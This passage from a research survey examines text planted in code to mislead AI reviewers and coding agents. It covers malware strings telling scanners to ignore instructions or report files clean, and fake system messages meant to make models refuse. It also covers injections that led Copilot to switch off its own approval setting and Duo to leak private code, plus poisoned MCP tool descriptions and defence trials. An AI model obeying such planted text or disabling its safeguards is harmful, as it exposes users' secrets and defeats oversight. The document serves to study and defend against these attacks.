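Thornton attributes the difference from completion experiments to the task. In completion, the comment tells the model what to write, whereas in review it has to override something the model can see. Thornton is surely right about completion. A to-do comment that asks for an insecure page can't be false, because the page doesn't exist yet, and a model that builds it has done what the comment says. In review, a claim that a query is safe can be false, and the model can check it against the query.

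Thornton supports the contrast between completion and review with figures from different kinds of attack. The main figure, HACKODE's 76%, came from comments tailored to the model, whereas Thornton's own comments were fixed. It is fairer to compare tailored comments in both tasks. In completion, INSEC's raised the rate of insecure code by around 50 percentage points, and in review, those in *ALIBI* succeeded over 90% of the time. Older models did badly at both tasks, so a model isn't protected just because it is reviewing code. The only published test on models as recent as Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 covers review, so their 1.3% isn't evidence about completion.

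The contrast probably holds for fixed comments, but its size is uncertain. The 85% in *Hidden in the Comments* is a poor guide to it, because the user had asked the models to carry out the comments. The inverted comments tested on SVEN and SafeCoder are the closest equivalent to Thornton's fixed false comments, and they lowered the share of secure code by 13 and 8 points. Both drops are larger than the net change for any of Thornton's models, but far smaller than 76%.

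The two tasks also overlap. A reviewer may also fix what it finds, which means writing code with the same comments in view. If it accepts the claim that the caller of `read_upload` has already checked the name, it has no reason to add a check.

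## Text addressed to AI reviewers found in malicious code

In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat researchers noticed a surge of customer scripts that used the company's servers as proxies to relay other people's internet traffic. During routine analysis, they found a script whose comments contained thousands of lines of repetitive text in several languages, addressed to AI code reviewers and automated audit systems.

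The English part described the file as harmless code from a legitimate private project, with no obfuscation or unauthorised data collection. It listed routine tasks for the script, such as handling events and changing web page elements. Lines in Spanish, Croatian, Estonian, Lithuanian and Latvian called the code a basic event-handling utility. Some of the labels introducing these languages are in French and others in English, which looks like unedited output from a chatbot or translation tool.

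The sample Cloudflare published contains only false claims, although Cloudflare calls the notices instructions. The claims are also careless, since a script that relays traffic on a server has no web page to change. The repetition gave the script away, because an honest programmer has little reason to reassure an automated auditor even once. Cloudflare says attackers sometimes scatter such comments through a script, and it copied that arrangement in its controlled experiment. It doesn't report whether the original notices ever got a script past its own AI reviewers.

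### Strings instead of comments

In two earlier finds often cited as examples of planted comments, the text was actually in a string, which the program stores as data.

The first publicly known example was a Windows program that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Compilers discard comments, so English text meant for a model examining a compiled program has to be stored as data, and Skynet's author put it in a C++ string. The text was an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that no malware had been detected.

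Check Point Research showed the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but there is no reason to think that such a blunt order would work better on their successors. The program seemed unfinished. It read the victim's private key for logging in to other computers, but printed it instead of sending it to anyone. The researchers could only guess why the author had included the text, and suggested curiosity as one possible reason.

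The other case involves npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi Security's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* describes eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, a package that imitated a popular add-on for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for mistakes. The imitation did no checking and, when installed, sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

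Version 1.2.1 assigned the planted text to a variable named `prompt`, which no other line used. The text asked the reader to forget everything it knew, then claimed that the code was legitimate and came from a tested internal environment. Like a comment, an unused string doesn't change what a program does, but it would remain after a tool stripped the comments out.

Koi Security doesn't know whether the text ever worked on any tool. The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads and found the package still available in December 2025, almost two years after its upload, but the package's survival isn't evidence that the text did work. npm left the package up even though OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), a record in a public vulnerability database, had listed it as malicious since February 2024. According to Koi Security, the databases flagged only version 1.1.6, so the attacker could avoid their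 warnings by publishing the same malicious code under new version numbers.

### Text meant to make a model refuse

Skynet's author wanted a clean verdict, but in 2026 some attackers tried to prevent any verdict. AI companies' safety filters can cut off a model's reply when the input or output seems to concern something like weapons or malware. Setting off a filter to block the analysis can be as useful to an attacker as getting a false one, because Evron found that some scanning software treats an unusable answer as a pass.

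The evidence for one early example is weaker than later reports suggest. In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published the source code of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reports a string meant to make Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue, found on the GitHub account of someone who had contributed to a copy of the worm. OX Security suspected that this person belonged to TeamPCP, partly because both had a fondness for cats, but could not be sure. Days later, Dataminr (2026) listed such strings among TeamPCP's deliberate techniques. By June, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) placed the string in the leaked code itself, although OX Security had reported it only on the contributor's account.

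The June cases are much better documented. Attackers uploaded infected packages to PyPI, the Python package registry, in a wave that researchers call Hades. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a JavaScript file in these packages that opens with a large block comment, followed by heavily disguised malicious code. The comment contains fake system instructions and material that AI companies forbid their models to discuss.

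Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a similar file from the same family of worms. Its opening text resembled classified documents about weapon systems and did not include a request to report the file as safe. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, writes that the text was not a comment, but probably means that it wasn't an ordinary programmer's comment. Plain English at the top of a JavaScript file would stop the file from running unless the text was inside a comment or a string.

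Accounts conflict on what the Hades text asked for. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) quotes the security company StepSecurity, which found that the text told a model to ignore the code below it and report the package as clean. Socket's description is compatible with both accounts, because one comment could contain both fake instructions and forbidden material. Zscaler also lists two variants of the file, which may have contained different text. Which account is right matters because a careful operator can notice a refusal and send the file to a person, but a false "clean" result looks the same as a correct one.

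Cohen also tested the file on several models, using chatbots, direct connections for software, the coding agent Claude Code and a model running on a local machine:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setting | Blocked |
| Gemini, through the software connection | Blocked |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | Caught the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen | Caught the malware and the planted text |

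In the blocked cases, the replies had begun to describe the suspicious code when the filter deleted them. The models had evidently not been misled, so this attack is quite different from the false safety claims in the review experiments.

However, Cohen doesn't report running the same file with the opening text removed. The file contained real malware, which can trigger safety filters on its own, so some of the refusals might have happened without the planted text. Cohen also doesn't give the model versions or the number of runs, and warns that results will change as companies adjust their filters.

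Even if the text reliably made an AI reviewer refuse to analyze the code, it would defeat only one kind of check. According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026), the company quarantined six of the infected packages within 30 minutes of their publication on 8 June. The attackers had uploaded them with Bun, a JavaScript tool rarely used to publish Python packages. Socket also notes that conventional detection rules still work on the file.

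Socket has also reported an npm package that combines comments meant to trigger refusals with context flooding, which fills the model's input with so much text that the model may miss the malicious part. Judging by Cloudflare's results on file size, the flooding may help the attacker more than the comments do.

macOS.Gaslight, which SentinelLABS named and described in June, takes another approach. It is a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Mac and can steal passwords and browser data. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. Like Skynet, it is a compiled program, so its planted text is stored as data. The text consists of 38 fake system messages, laid out like the messages that analysis software passes to a model. They report that access has expired, that memory or disk space has run out and that operations keep failing. The apparent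 aim is to make the model abandon or shorten its analysis.

The messages make false claims about the model's own working conditions, which the malware's code cannot contradict. A model could check the disk only if it were able to run commands. SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on any model. Conventional antivirus engines on VirusTotal had not flagged the sample a month after its upload, but that isn't evidence that the planted text works, because the text was aimed at language models.

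### What a find can show

These finds show that attackers try this, and that at least one of them is probably working for or with a state. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, partly because a single decision can produce many infected files. Socket's count for the worm campaign includes 60 malicious uploads to PyPI, and the infected files with the opening comment follow the same pattern. The worm's source code has been public since May, so copycats can reuse it, and even the number of groups involved is uncertain.

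The finds are an even worse guide to how often planted text succeeds, because success makes a file harder to find. Let s be the share of planted texts that fool the reviewer. Let a be the chance that someone discovers the file even though the reviewer was fooled, and b the chance of discovery when the reviewer was not fooled. Among the files that people discover, the share in which the text had worked is

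s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b).

Suppose, hypothetically, that the text works in 400 of 1,000 files, and that investigators find 5% of those 400 by other means and 80% of the remaining 600. The text would then appear to work in 20 of the 500 discovered files, or 4%, although the true rate is 40%. If other checks would catch the file anyway, as with the six packages that Endor Labs quarantined, the two discovery rates are close together and the distortion is small. If nobody double-checks a single scanner, the discovery rate for files where the text works could be close to zero.

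Planted text can also make a file easier to find. Koi Security trains its scanner to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and the line in the npm package triggered the alert. Known malware may therefore overrepresent clumsy planted text, and it almost certainly underrepresents effective planted text. The published cases are not enough to tell which error is larger.

False claims that read like ordinary comments would be the hardest to find. Every text described here either openly addresses a model or contains something no programmer would write in ordinary code. The comment in `read_upload` does neither, and a researcher who found it beside a real flaw would naturally take it for a programmer's mistake. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tailored comments made roughly this kind of claim, so an attacker using them might leave nothing recognisable as an attack.

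Most of the reports also come from companies that sell security products, which have a commercial reason to publicise a new trick and less reason to write about later uses of it. The number of reports therefore doesn't track the number of attempts.

A better estimate would start with malware that investigators caught for reasons unrelated to any text addressed to AI reviewers. SentinelLABS found macOS.Gaslight through an update to Apple's malware detection, and Endor Labs' lead was an odd upload tool. Counting how many of these files contain such text would remove much of the distortion, and running each file through a model with and without the text would show whether the text worked. Nobody seems to have published such a count, and it would still miss malware that no one has caught.

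## Benchmarks and demonstrations with coding agents

The text planted in malware was meant to influence a verdict, but text that steers a coding agent can also make it loosen a setting, leak a secret or change code it wasn't asked to touch. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on commercial tools in 2025. Few have measured how often the attacks work, and no published measurement seems to isolate the effect of comments.

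### Copilot and its own approval setting

Copilot's agent mode works inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes user confirmation as the main defence against planted instructions. The agent had to ask before it took a sensitive step such as installing an extension. It could read files without asking, because constant questions would have been tedious. It could also edit files without asking. The editor then offered buttons to keep or undo each edit, but the agent had already saved the change to disk.

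Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack on Copilot's coding agent. The agent could edit the project's settings file, which included a setting that turned off all confirmations. Rehberger put instructions in a source file and then used Copilot's chat on it. The agent changed the setting, which took effect at once, and ran a command that opened the computer's calculator. Security researchers often use the calculator as harmless proof that an attacker could have run something worse.

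Anyone whose text ends up in a file that a developer opens with the agent could have tried this, including a contributor or a package author. Rehberger used a source file because it was the easiest place to test, and expected text from a web page or another tool to work too.

The agent's permissions contributed to the flaw as much as the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. The first planted instruction was to make a one-line edit to a project file, which is ordinary work for a coding agent. After the agent made that edit, the user had no chance to refuse the next command.

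A developer might notice such instructions in a comment, so Rehberger also tried a version in invisible characters. It worked several times but was much less reliable. Models often refused to act on it, and VS Code usually highlights unusual characters. An attacker therefore has some reason to prefer a readable comment.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem. The public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-53773. The entry, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), dates from 12 August and gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The next day, American officials recorded that there was no known exploitation.

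Accounts of the fix seem to conflict. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code and reported that Microsoft's August updates had fixed it, but the catalogue entry names only Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft product. GitHub wrote in August that VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the project, but the settings file Rehberger used was inside it. A further protection, which made the agent ask before editing sensitive files, was then only in the editor's test version and reached ordinary users on 11 September (Visual Studio Code, *August 2025 (version 1.104)*, 2025). Microsoft may have shipped a narrower fix for VS Code in August, which would reconcile the accounts.

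The September release also renamed the setting that turns off all confirmations and did not carry over users' previous choices, so people who wanted it had to turn it on again and click past a warning. The developers had found that users were enabling it without thinking hard about the consequences.

Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), a November advisory, describes a way around the new protection for sensitive files. An attacker could place a malicious file in a project and wait for a user to ask Copilot to review it. Microsoft fixed this in version 1.105.0 and knew of no attacks. The advisory doesn't describe the file's contents, so it isn't evidence about comments in particular.

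### GitLab Duo

Duo, the assistant of the code-hosting service GitLab, ran on Anthropic's Claude. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (2025) describes how the company's researchers hid instructions in several parts of a project, including its source code. Duo responded to the instructions in every place they tried. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made or which version of Claude they tested.

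In the main demonstration, the attacker proposes a change to a public project and hides the instructions in the source code of that change. The victim opens the page and asks Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo uses everything on the page to answer, so the instructions enter its input.

Duo had the same permissions as its user, so it could read the victim's private projects. It fetched code from one of them and encoded it in the URL of an image in its reply. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the attacker's server. The attacker presumably had to know which private change to ask for, although Legit Security points out that GitLab's URLs follow a simple pattern.

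Other hidden instructions made Duo recommend a malicious JavaScript package, vouch for a dangerous link, or present a malicious change as safe. The last attack had the same goal as the review experiments, but used an instruction instead of a false claim about the code.

Legit Security told GitLab about the problem in February 2025 and published its findings in May, after GitLab released a patch. The patch stops Duo from displaying images, forms and similar elements that point to outside sites. Legit Security says GitLab also confirmed a fix for the prompt injection itself, but it describes only the change to what Duo displays. Blocking outside images prevents the leak but wouldn't stop hidden text from changing what Duo recommends.

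The case is also weaker evidence about code comments than it may seem. Legit Security's summary mentions "a hidden comment", which may mean a remark in a discussion rather than a code comment. The account of the main demonstration places the injected text in the source file but doesn't specify that it was in a comment. In another example, the researchers disguised the text inside a web address.

### An instruction in a file name

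Copilot's chat included the names of a project's files in its prompt, so a file name, like other identifiers, could carry an injection. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a file whose name was an instruction for any AI assistant to open it and follow its contents. The file contained instructions to run a script that was also in the project. With Claude Sonnet 4, saying hello to Copilot was enough to trigger the attack, though it didn't work every time and some of the actions needed the user's approval.

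Microsoft decided in October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability, citing Workspace Trust, a VS Code feature that lets people open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode. That mode disables Copilot's chat, so a user who can talk to the agent has already marked the project as trusted.

Microsoft's position is reasonable for a folder downloaded from a stranger, since marking it as trusted also allows other automatic features to run. It fits shared projects less well, because a user marks a folder as trusted once, but colleagues and contributors keep adding files, and the earlier decision covers each new comment or file name. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that users could browse a new folder safely and decide about trust later. That gives them a chance to spot a strange file name, though they would probably miss a false claim in an ordinary comment.

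### Docstrings that become part of the prompt

An agent normally comes across a comment only if it opens the file. Some docstrings reach the model without that step, because software puts them in the prompt on purpose. Developers who build agents give them tools, which are often just Python functions, and the model needs a description of each one to know when to use it. Here is an invented example:

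```python
def to_euros(amount: float, currency: str) -> float:
    """Convert an amount of money into euros."""
    return amount * rate(currency)
```

From this, an agent framework produces something like the following for the model:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `to_euros` |
| Description | Convert an amount of money into euros. |
| Inputs | `amount` (number), `currency` (text) |

*Tools*, in the documentation for the widely used LangChain framework, explains that a function's docstring becomes the tool's description by default, though developers can write a separate one. *Function tools*, in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), states that the docstring "is sent to the LLM" and advises developers to make it comprehensive. ADK also uses the function's name, its inputs and their default values. In Java and Kotlin, it can take the description from a documentation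 comment, so even text that the compiler ignores can become part of the prompt.

A tool's description doesn't include the body of the function, so a model choosing a tool can't check the docstring against the code unless it also has access to the source. If the docstring describes a clean-up tool as deleting only temporary files, the model will plan on that basis, even if the function deletes everything. Running Python with the option that removes docstrings wouldn't be a sensible precaution, because it would remove the descriptions that the tools depend on.

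Tool docstrings are a risk mainly when other people wrote the tools, since a docstring that developers write themselves is part of their own prompt. Many agents get other people's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs called servers, which each offer a set of tools.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed how a server could abuse its tool descriptions. The company wrote a Python tool that added two numbers. Its long docstring had instructions for the model to read files containing access keys, pass their contents to the tool in a spare input, and not mention this to the user. It also included the false claim that the tool wouldn't work without that input. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions.

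Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but its simplified summary did not show the stolen key. Luca Beurer-Kellner (2025), who co-wrote the report, said in a separate post that the user saw only that a tool existed, while the model saw the whole docstring.

In a second experiment, the adding tool's docstring described a supposed side effect on an email-sending tool from a trusted server. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent didn't have to use the adding tool, because the tool's description was already in the prompt. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that this happens because an agent asks each server for its tool descriptions as soon as it connects.

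A server can also change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends that agents show users the full text and check that it hasn't changed since approval.

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier among the providers susceptible to the attack, but both of its demonstrations used a single agent, Cursor. It doesn't report how often they failed.

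The attacker gains more from the docstring when the server runs remotely. Beurer-Kellner's server ran on the user's own computer, where a malicious program could usually read the key files without involving a model. A remote server's code can't open files on the user's computer, but the docstring lets the server's owner reach them through the agent.

Some tools also turn ordinary comments into prompts by design. Aider does this with marker comments, and VS Code added a similar feature in its September 2025 release. When a comment starts with TODO, the editor offers to start a coding agent session to handle it. If someone else wrote the comment, clicking the offer submits that person's text as the user's request.

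### Planted instructions in source files, by folder

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this attack in source files. The researchers planted an instruction in real open-source projects, then asked an agent to explore them and explain what the code does and how it is organised. The agent was OpenCode, an open-source program, running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with permission to run commands without asking. The researchers worded the instruction as an override telling the agent to run a script in the project, and invented the reason that this would check whether the project was ready for work.

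An attack succeeded only if the script actually ran. Day and colleagues split the success rate into two parts:

attack success rate = R × C,

where R is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file with the planted text, and C is the share of those sessions in which it then ran the script.

For source files two folder levels down, where most projects keep their main code, the agent opened the file in 86% of sessions and the attack succeeded in 38%. The attack therefore succeeded in about 44% of the sessions where the agent opened the file (0.38 / 0.86). One level deeper, the attack succeeded in 24% of all sessions. Its success rate once the file was opened stayed at roughly 40%, so the agent must have opened the file in only about 60% of sessions. At the fourth level, the attack succeeded in 8.5% of all sessions, because the agent opened the file less often and also followed the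 injected instructions less often when it did.

A request to explain a whole project sends the agent through many files, so these values of R are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. An agent fixing one function may never open a file in a distant folder. But an attacker who knows which part of a project people are working on can choose a file the agent is likely to open.

The value of C seems less stable. Day and colleagues also ran several tests with the text in a README file, using the same ten projects as for the source files. In one, the attack succeeded in 25.7% of sessions. Another compared positions within the file. Among sessions in which the agent opened the file, it obeyed in 8% when the text was at the beginning, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. The second test used a plainer version of the instruction, perhaps without the invented reason, which may explain the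 gap. If so, a few words of justification made the attack at least three times as successful.

Day and colleagues suggest that an agent that has already read most of a file treats a late instruction as part of the documentation, which fits the decline from 8% to 2%. But a file counts as reached in R once the agent opens it, and OpenCode reads only 200 lines at a time by default, so the agent may not have read some of the late instructions. It did read the end of the file in at least some sessions, because it obeyed instructions there in 20% of cases when the researchers surrounded them with imitations of the markers that separate system messages from other text in the model's input. With these imitation markers, the end was the most effective position for the attack.

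Project structure also affected the results. In a test on all 100 projects, again with the text in the README, the attack succeeded in 44% of sessions on projects with the simplest structure and 26.5% of sessions on those that divided their code most thoroughly into separate parts. The agent opened the README almost equally often in both groups, so most of the difference came from how often it obeyed the text.

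Day and colleagues list source comments among the places where an attacker could hide instructions, but the 38% rate is for source files as a whole. The rate also comes from a single open-weight model, and the planted text was about as blunt as the hidden instructions that most of the models in Nakibly and Babo's tests never followed. The rate for a current commercial agent could be far lower.

### Malicious code instead of planted text

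Some benchmarks that look relevant don't test whether agents believe or obey injected text. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial agents on 20 real projects with malicious code added to their test or configuration files. The code sent a secret to an outside server, and the agent only had to run it in the course of its work.

The main experiment used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, in 1,920 runs. The success rate depended heavily on what the user had asked for:

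| Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The agent was also least likely to warn the user when asked to run the tests. The same pattern held for Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable in Codex than in OpenCode, so vulnerability depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. An attack success rate for a model alone could therefore be misleading.

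The user's phrasing mattered less. Very short, vague requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, but Zhu and colleagues give two explanations that seem to conflict. In their summary, they attribute the drop to agents doing less work, but in their discussion of the results, they attribute it to agents exploring more and finding the malicious code.

These rates don't transfer to comments, but they suggest how a comment could help an attacker who has also planted code. Programmers often leave notes asking colleagues to run the tests after a change. An agent that follows such a note while fixing a bug would be doing the riskiest task in the table, although the user had asked for the safest. Zhu and colleagues didn't test comments combined with planted code.

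In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), attacks on Cursor succeeded in 66.9–84.1% of cases, depending on the project. The follow-up article *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) makes clear that the planted text was in a coding rule file, but people may mistake the 84% figure, too, for a success rate for comments. Developers add rule files to tell the agent how to behave, so an agent has much better reason to obey one than to obey a comment. The tests also used 2025 versions of Cursor and Copilot with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced.

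### What nobody has measured

*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks that reach an agent while it is working, reviews earlier research on prompt injection against coding agents. The studies it covers placed injected text in outside resources, tool descriptions, reusable sets of instructions called skills, issues, pull requests and configuration files, but not in source code comments. Munir and colleagues did test comments separately. However, they used code-completion models and state that their results measure compliance, not the success of a complete attack.

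A suitable experiment would plant the same instruction in a comment, a docstring, a string and a README, in otherwise identical projects, and give current agents ordinary tasks. It would report separately how often the agents read the text, how often they tried to act on it, and how often the tool's permissions stopped them. Without these separate figures, a low success rate could mean that the model resisted the instruction or that it never opened the file.

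Even that experiment would cover only planted instructions, as do nearly all the studies and demonstrations above. Their false claims, such as the one in Invariant Labs' docstring, served to support an instruction. None of these tested how an agent responds to a comment that misdescribes the code but contains no instruction.

If a user requests a download page and the agent believes the comment in `read_upload`, the agent may write a page that passes on whatever name a visitor types. The agent would have run no suspicious command and changed no settings, and the user may well approve the edit because it does what they requested. A benchmark that checks only for a planted script or a leaked secret would record a failed attack. Researchers would have to attack the finished page to count this as a success, much as Gong and colleagues ran working exploits against the code that their reviewers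 had approved.

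## Trials of defences

A defence can act before the model reads the code, in the instructions that come with the code, inside the model, or after the model has answered. Most trials have used code review, where missed flaws are easy to count. Few have measured a defence's side effects, such as extra false alarms or worse code, and hardly any have tested defences on current coding agents.

### Removing comments and neutralising names

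The simplest defence is to delete every comment before the model sees the file. A program can do this reliably because a language's syntax defines where comments start and end. Cloudflare recommends it as "trivial but highly effective", along with replacing variable names with neutral ones such as `variable1` so that a reassuring name can't sway the model. Cloudflare reports no trial of either measure.

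Cloudflare's own experiment gives little reason to expect a large gain from deleting comments, since the false safety notices clearly misled only one of its seven models, mostly on files too long for that model to read in full. Still, deleting comments has little downside for a company that scans strangers' scripts. It should also defeat the opening comments in the Hades packages, which seem designed to make a model refuse, because the model would never receive them. It wouldn't remove text in strings, where Skynet and the fake ESLint package carry their injections.

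Thornton tested comment removal on four commercial models reviewing code with false comments. With the comments removed, the models together caught 93.2% of the flaws. Thornton concluded that removal hurts weaker models by taking away helpful context, but this conclusion rests on DeepSeek Chat, whose detection rate fell from 93.0% with the false comments to 89.0% without them. Removing the comments leaves bare code, on which DeepSeek Chat also scored 89.0% in the main experiment. There, Thornton compared the same two figures and reported the difference as non-significant (p = 0.22).

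The removed comments were false, so the model probably lost no helpful context. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher with comments removed (96.9% and 95.9%) than with the adversarial comments in place (94.0% and 91.9%). The defence trial did not include the three open-weight models, which were weaker. Removing accurate comments may well lower scores, but this trial doesn't show that.

The evidence on neutral names is mixed. In tests by Shen and colleagues, most models did far better with placeholders than with false names, so neutralising the names would have undone nearly all the damage. But when Le, Pham and colleagues replaced accurate names with neutral ones, the models' summaries of classes became much worse. Judging whether a script is malicious depends partly on knowing what it is for, so Cloudflare's advice could make its reviewers less accurate on ordinary code.

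### Cleaning only what looks suspicious

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, describe a filter that leaves most of a file alone. It picks out the comments, strings, names and stretches of code that seem cut off from the rest of the program, and checks each piece in up to three ways. Simple rules catch things like invisible characters and phrases that override instructions. A small model on the defender's own machine then measures how improbable the tokens are, which exposes the odd character sequences of attacks such as INSEC. If the piece passes both checks, the filter may neutralise it and see how much the small model's prediction changes:

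s(n) = JSD(π(X), π(X without n)).

Here X is the whole input, n is the piece, and π gives the small model's probabilities for the next token or for its verdict. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the score passes a threshold, the filter cleans the piece in the copy that goes to the main model and leaves the original file unchanged.

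Cheng and colleagues tested the filter on six families of attack. The attack success rate fell from 27% to 8% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18% to 6% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and from 24% to 8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three are small, cheap models. The attacks also used names and decoy code, so the figures aren't rates for comments alone.

The filter also damaged harmless code. On one set of programming exercises, the share of solutions that passed the tests fell by 6.2 percentage points. On code from real repositories, exact matches fell from 100% to 67%, which suggests the filter altered about a third of the harmless samples.

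The filter did much worse against attackers who knew how it worked. Cheng and colleagues measured its AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random planted piece above a random harmless one, where guessing scores 0.5. The filter scored 0.82 against ordinary attacks and 0.62 to 0.74 against the three informed ones. They describe this as holding up, but 0.62 is closer to guessing than to the original score.

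The influence score also cannot reliably separate malicious comments from honest ones, because it only measures how much a comment matters to the prediction. An honest comment that explains why a check is unnecessary can matter just as much, and a developer's own to-do note would probably score highest of all.

### Telling the model to distrust comments

Thornton gave five commercial models a prompt telling them to treat all comments and docstrings as untrusted and to judge only the executable code. With the ordinary prompt, adversarial comments had made the models miss 14 flaws that they caught in code without comments, and the warning reduced the number of such misses to four. If the misses were independent and the warning had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the warning probably had some effect.

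A third prompt told the models to list the program's data entry points and dangerous operations, then trace the paths between them. Ten misses remained, and Thornton suspects that the fixed method made the models less likely to spot unexpected problems, such as timing or logic flaws. A warning needs no extra model calls, but it would probably cause false alarms on code that an honest comment would have explained. Thornton's trials included no safe code, so they could not measure this.

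Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that such instructions mostly failed against tailored comments. They also found that a separate reading of the code alone helped some systems, and that filtering out claims that can't be checked let under 3% through.

Warnings may work better against comments that give commands than against comments that make claims. *EVOMAL* (2026) examines agents that keep a library of reusable code, called skills, and write new skills based on old ones. An attacker plants a skill whose comments present certain lines as mandatory, and the agent copies those lines into its own work. The defence was a paragraph in the agent's instructions that described such comments, said they might be a sign of tampering, and told the agent to copy only what the task needed. When the attacker had replaced the planted wording with synonyms, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 34.6%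 to 1.3%.

That agent could follow the warning without checking whether anything was true, because it only had to leave out lines the user's task didn't call for. The comment in `read_upload` doesn't ask the agent to copy anything, so the same warning wouldn't protect against it. The synonyms also kept the attack's general form, which the warning described in some detail.

### A second reading or a second tool

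Thornton also tried three defences that keep the comments. One reviewed each sample twice, with and without comments, and reported a flaw if either review found it. Another ran a static analyser and gave its findings to the model to confirm or reject. The last searched the comments for about 30 suspicious patterns and added a warning to the prompt when one matched. The table gives the share of flaws that each model caught.

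| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Two readings | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Analyser's findings added | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Warnings about suspicious comments | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% |

The double reading has an attractive property. A false comment can't hide a flaw that the model reliably finds in the bare code, however persuasive the comment is, because the second reading never includes it. The price is twice as many model calls and more false alarms. If each reading wrongly flagged 10% of safe code, and the errors were independent, the pair would flag

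1 − 0.9² = 19%.

The real increase would be smaller, because the same mistake would often occur in both readings. Some of the gain in detection may also come just from reading twice, which a comparison with two readings of the same text would have shown.

Giving the model a static analyser's findings worked best, but the samples favoured this defence. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysers could detect every flaw in the set, so the model presumably saw a correct hint almost every time. Real projects contain many flaws that analysers miss. Bandit, which Thornton used to check the Python samples, caught only about a fifth of the insecure completions in the experiment by Munir and colleagues. An attacker might also remove the hint, since some analysers allow comments to silence a warning. A reviewer that relies on the findings should run the analyser with that feature disabled.

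The gains are also smaller than Thornton's summary suggests. It compares the defences with a rate of 92.5% for the 100 samples with adversarial comments. But the percentages in the table fit 290 reviews per model, so they apparently include other kinds of false comment, some of which existed only for the first 30 samples, where the models caught more flaws even in bare code. Thornton says that the models missed 57 flaws with no defence, about twice as many as the adversarial comments alone would account for. If those 57 came from the same 1,160 reviews, the models caught

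(1,160 − 57) / 1,160 = 95.1%

without any help. The analyser's findings would then have added about two points and the second reading one.

On the same assumption, the warnings about suspicious comments recovered none of the 57 missed flaws. Thornton's explanation is that the comments hadn't caused those misses. Thornton reports that the analyser's findings raised DeepSeek Chat's score by 7.6 points, but that is measured from its score on bare code. Measured from its score with adversarial comments, as the other models' gains are, the gain is 3.6 points.

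### Screening code after the model has written it

For completion tools, a practical defence is to check the output and block whatever looks insecure. Munir and colleagues tested three of their five scoring programs as filters of this kind, using the completions that their ten models wrote under attack. Nobody had judged all the completions by hand, so they used the combined verdict of all five programs to decide which were insecure. They then used a second reference that left out the program under test, so that it wasn't judged partly against its own verdict.

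| Screen | Caught, judged by all five programs | Caught, judged by the other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| Program that traces visitors' input | 32.1% | 31.4% |
| Phi-3, a small language model | 71.0% | 67.9% |
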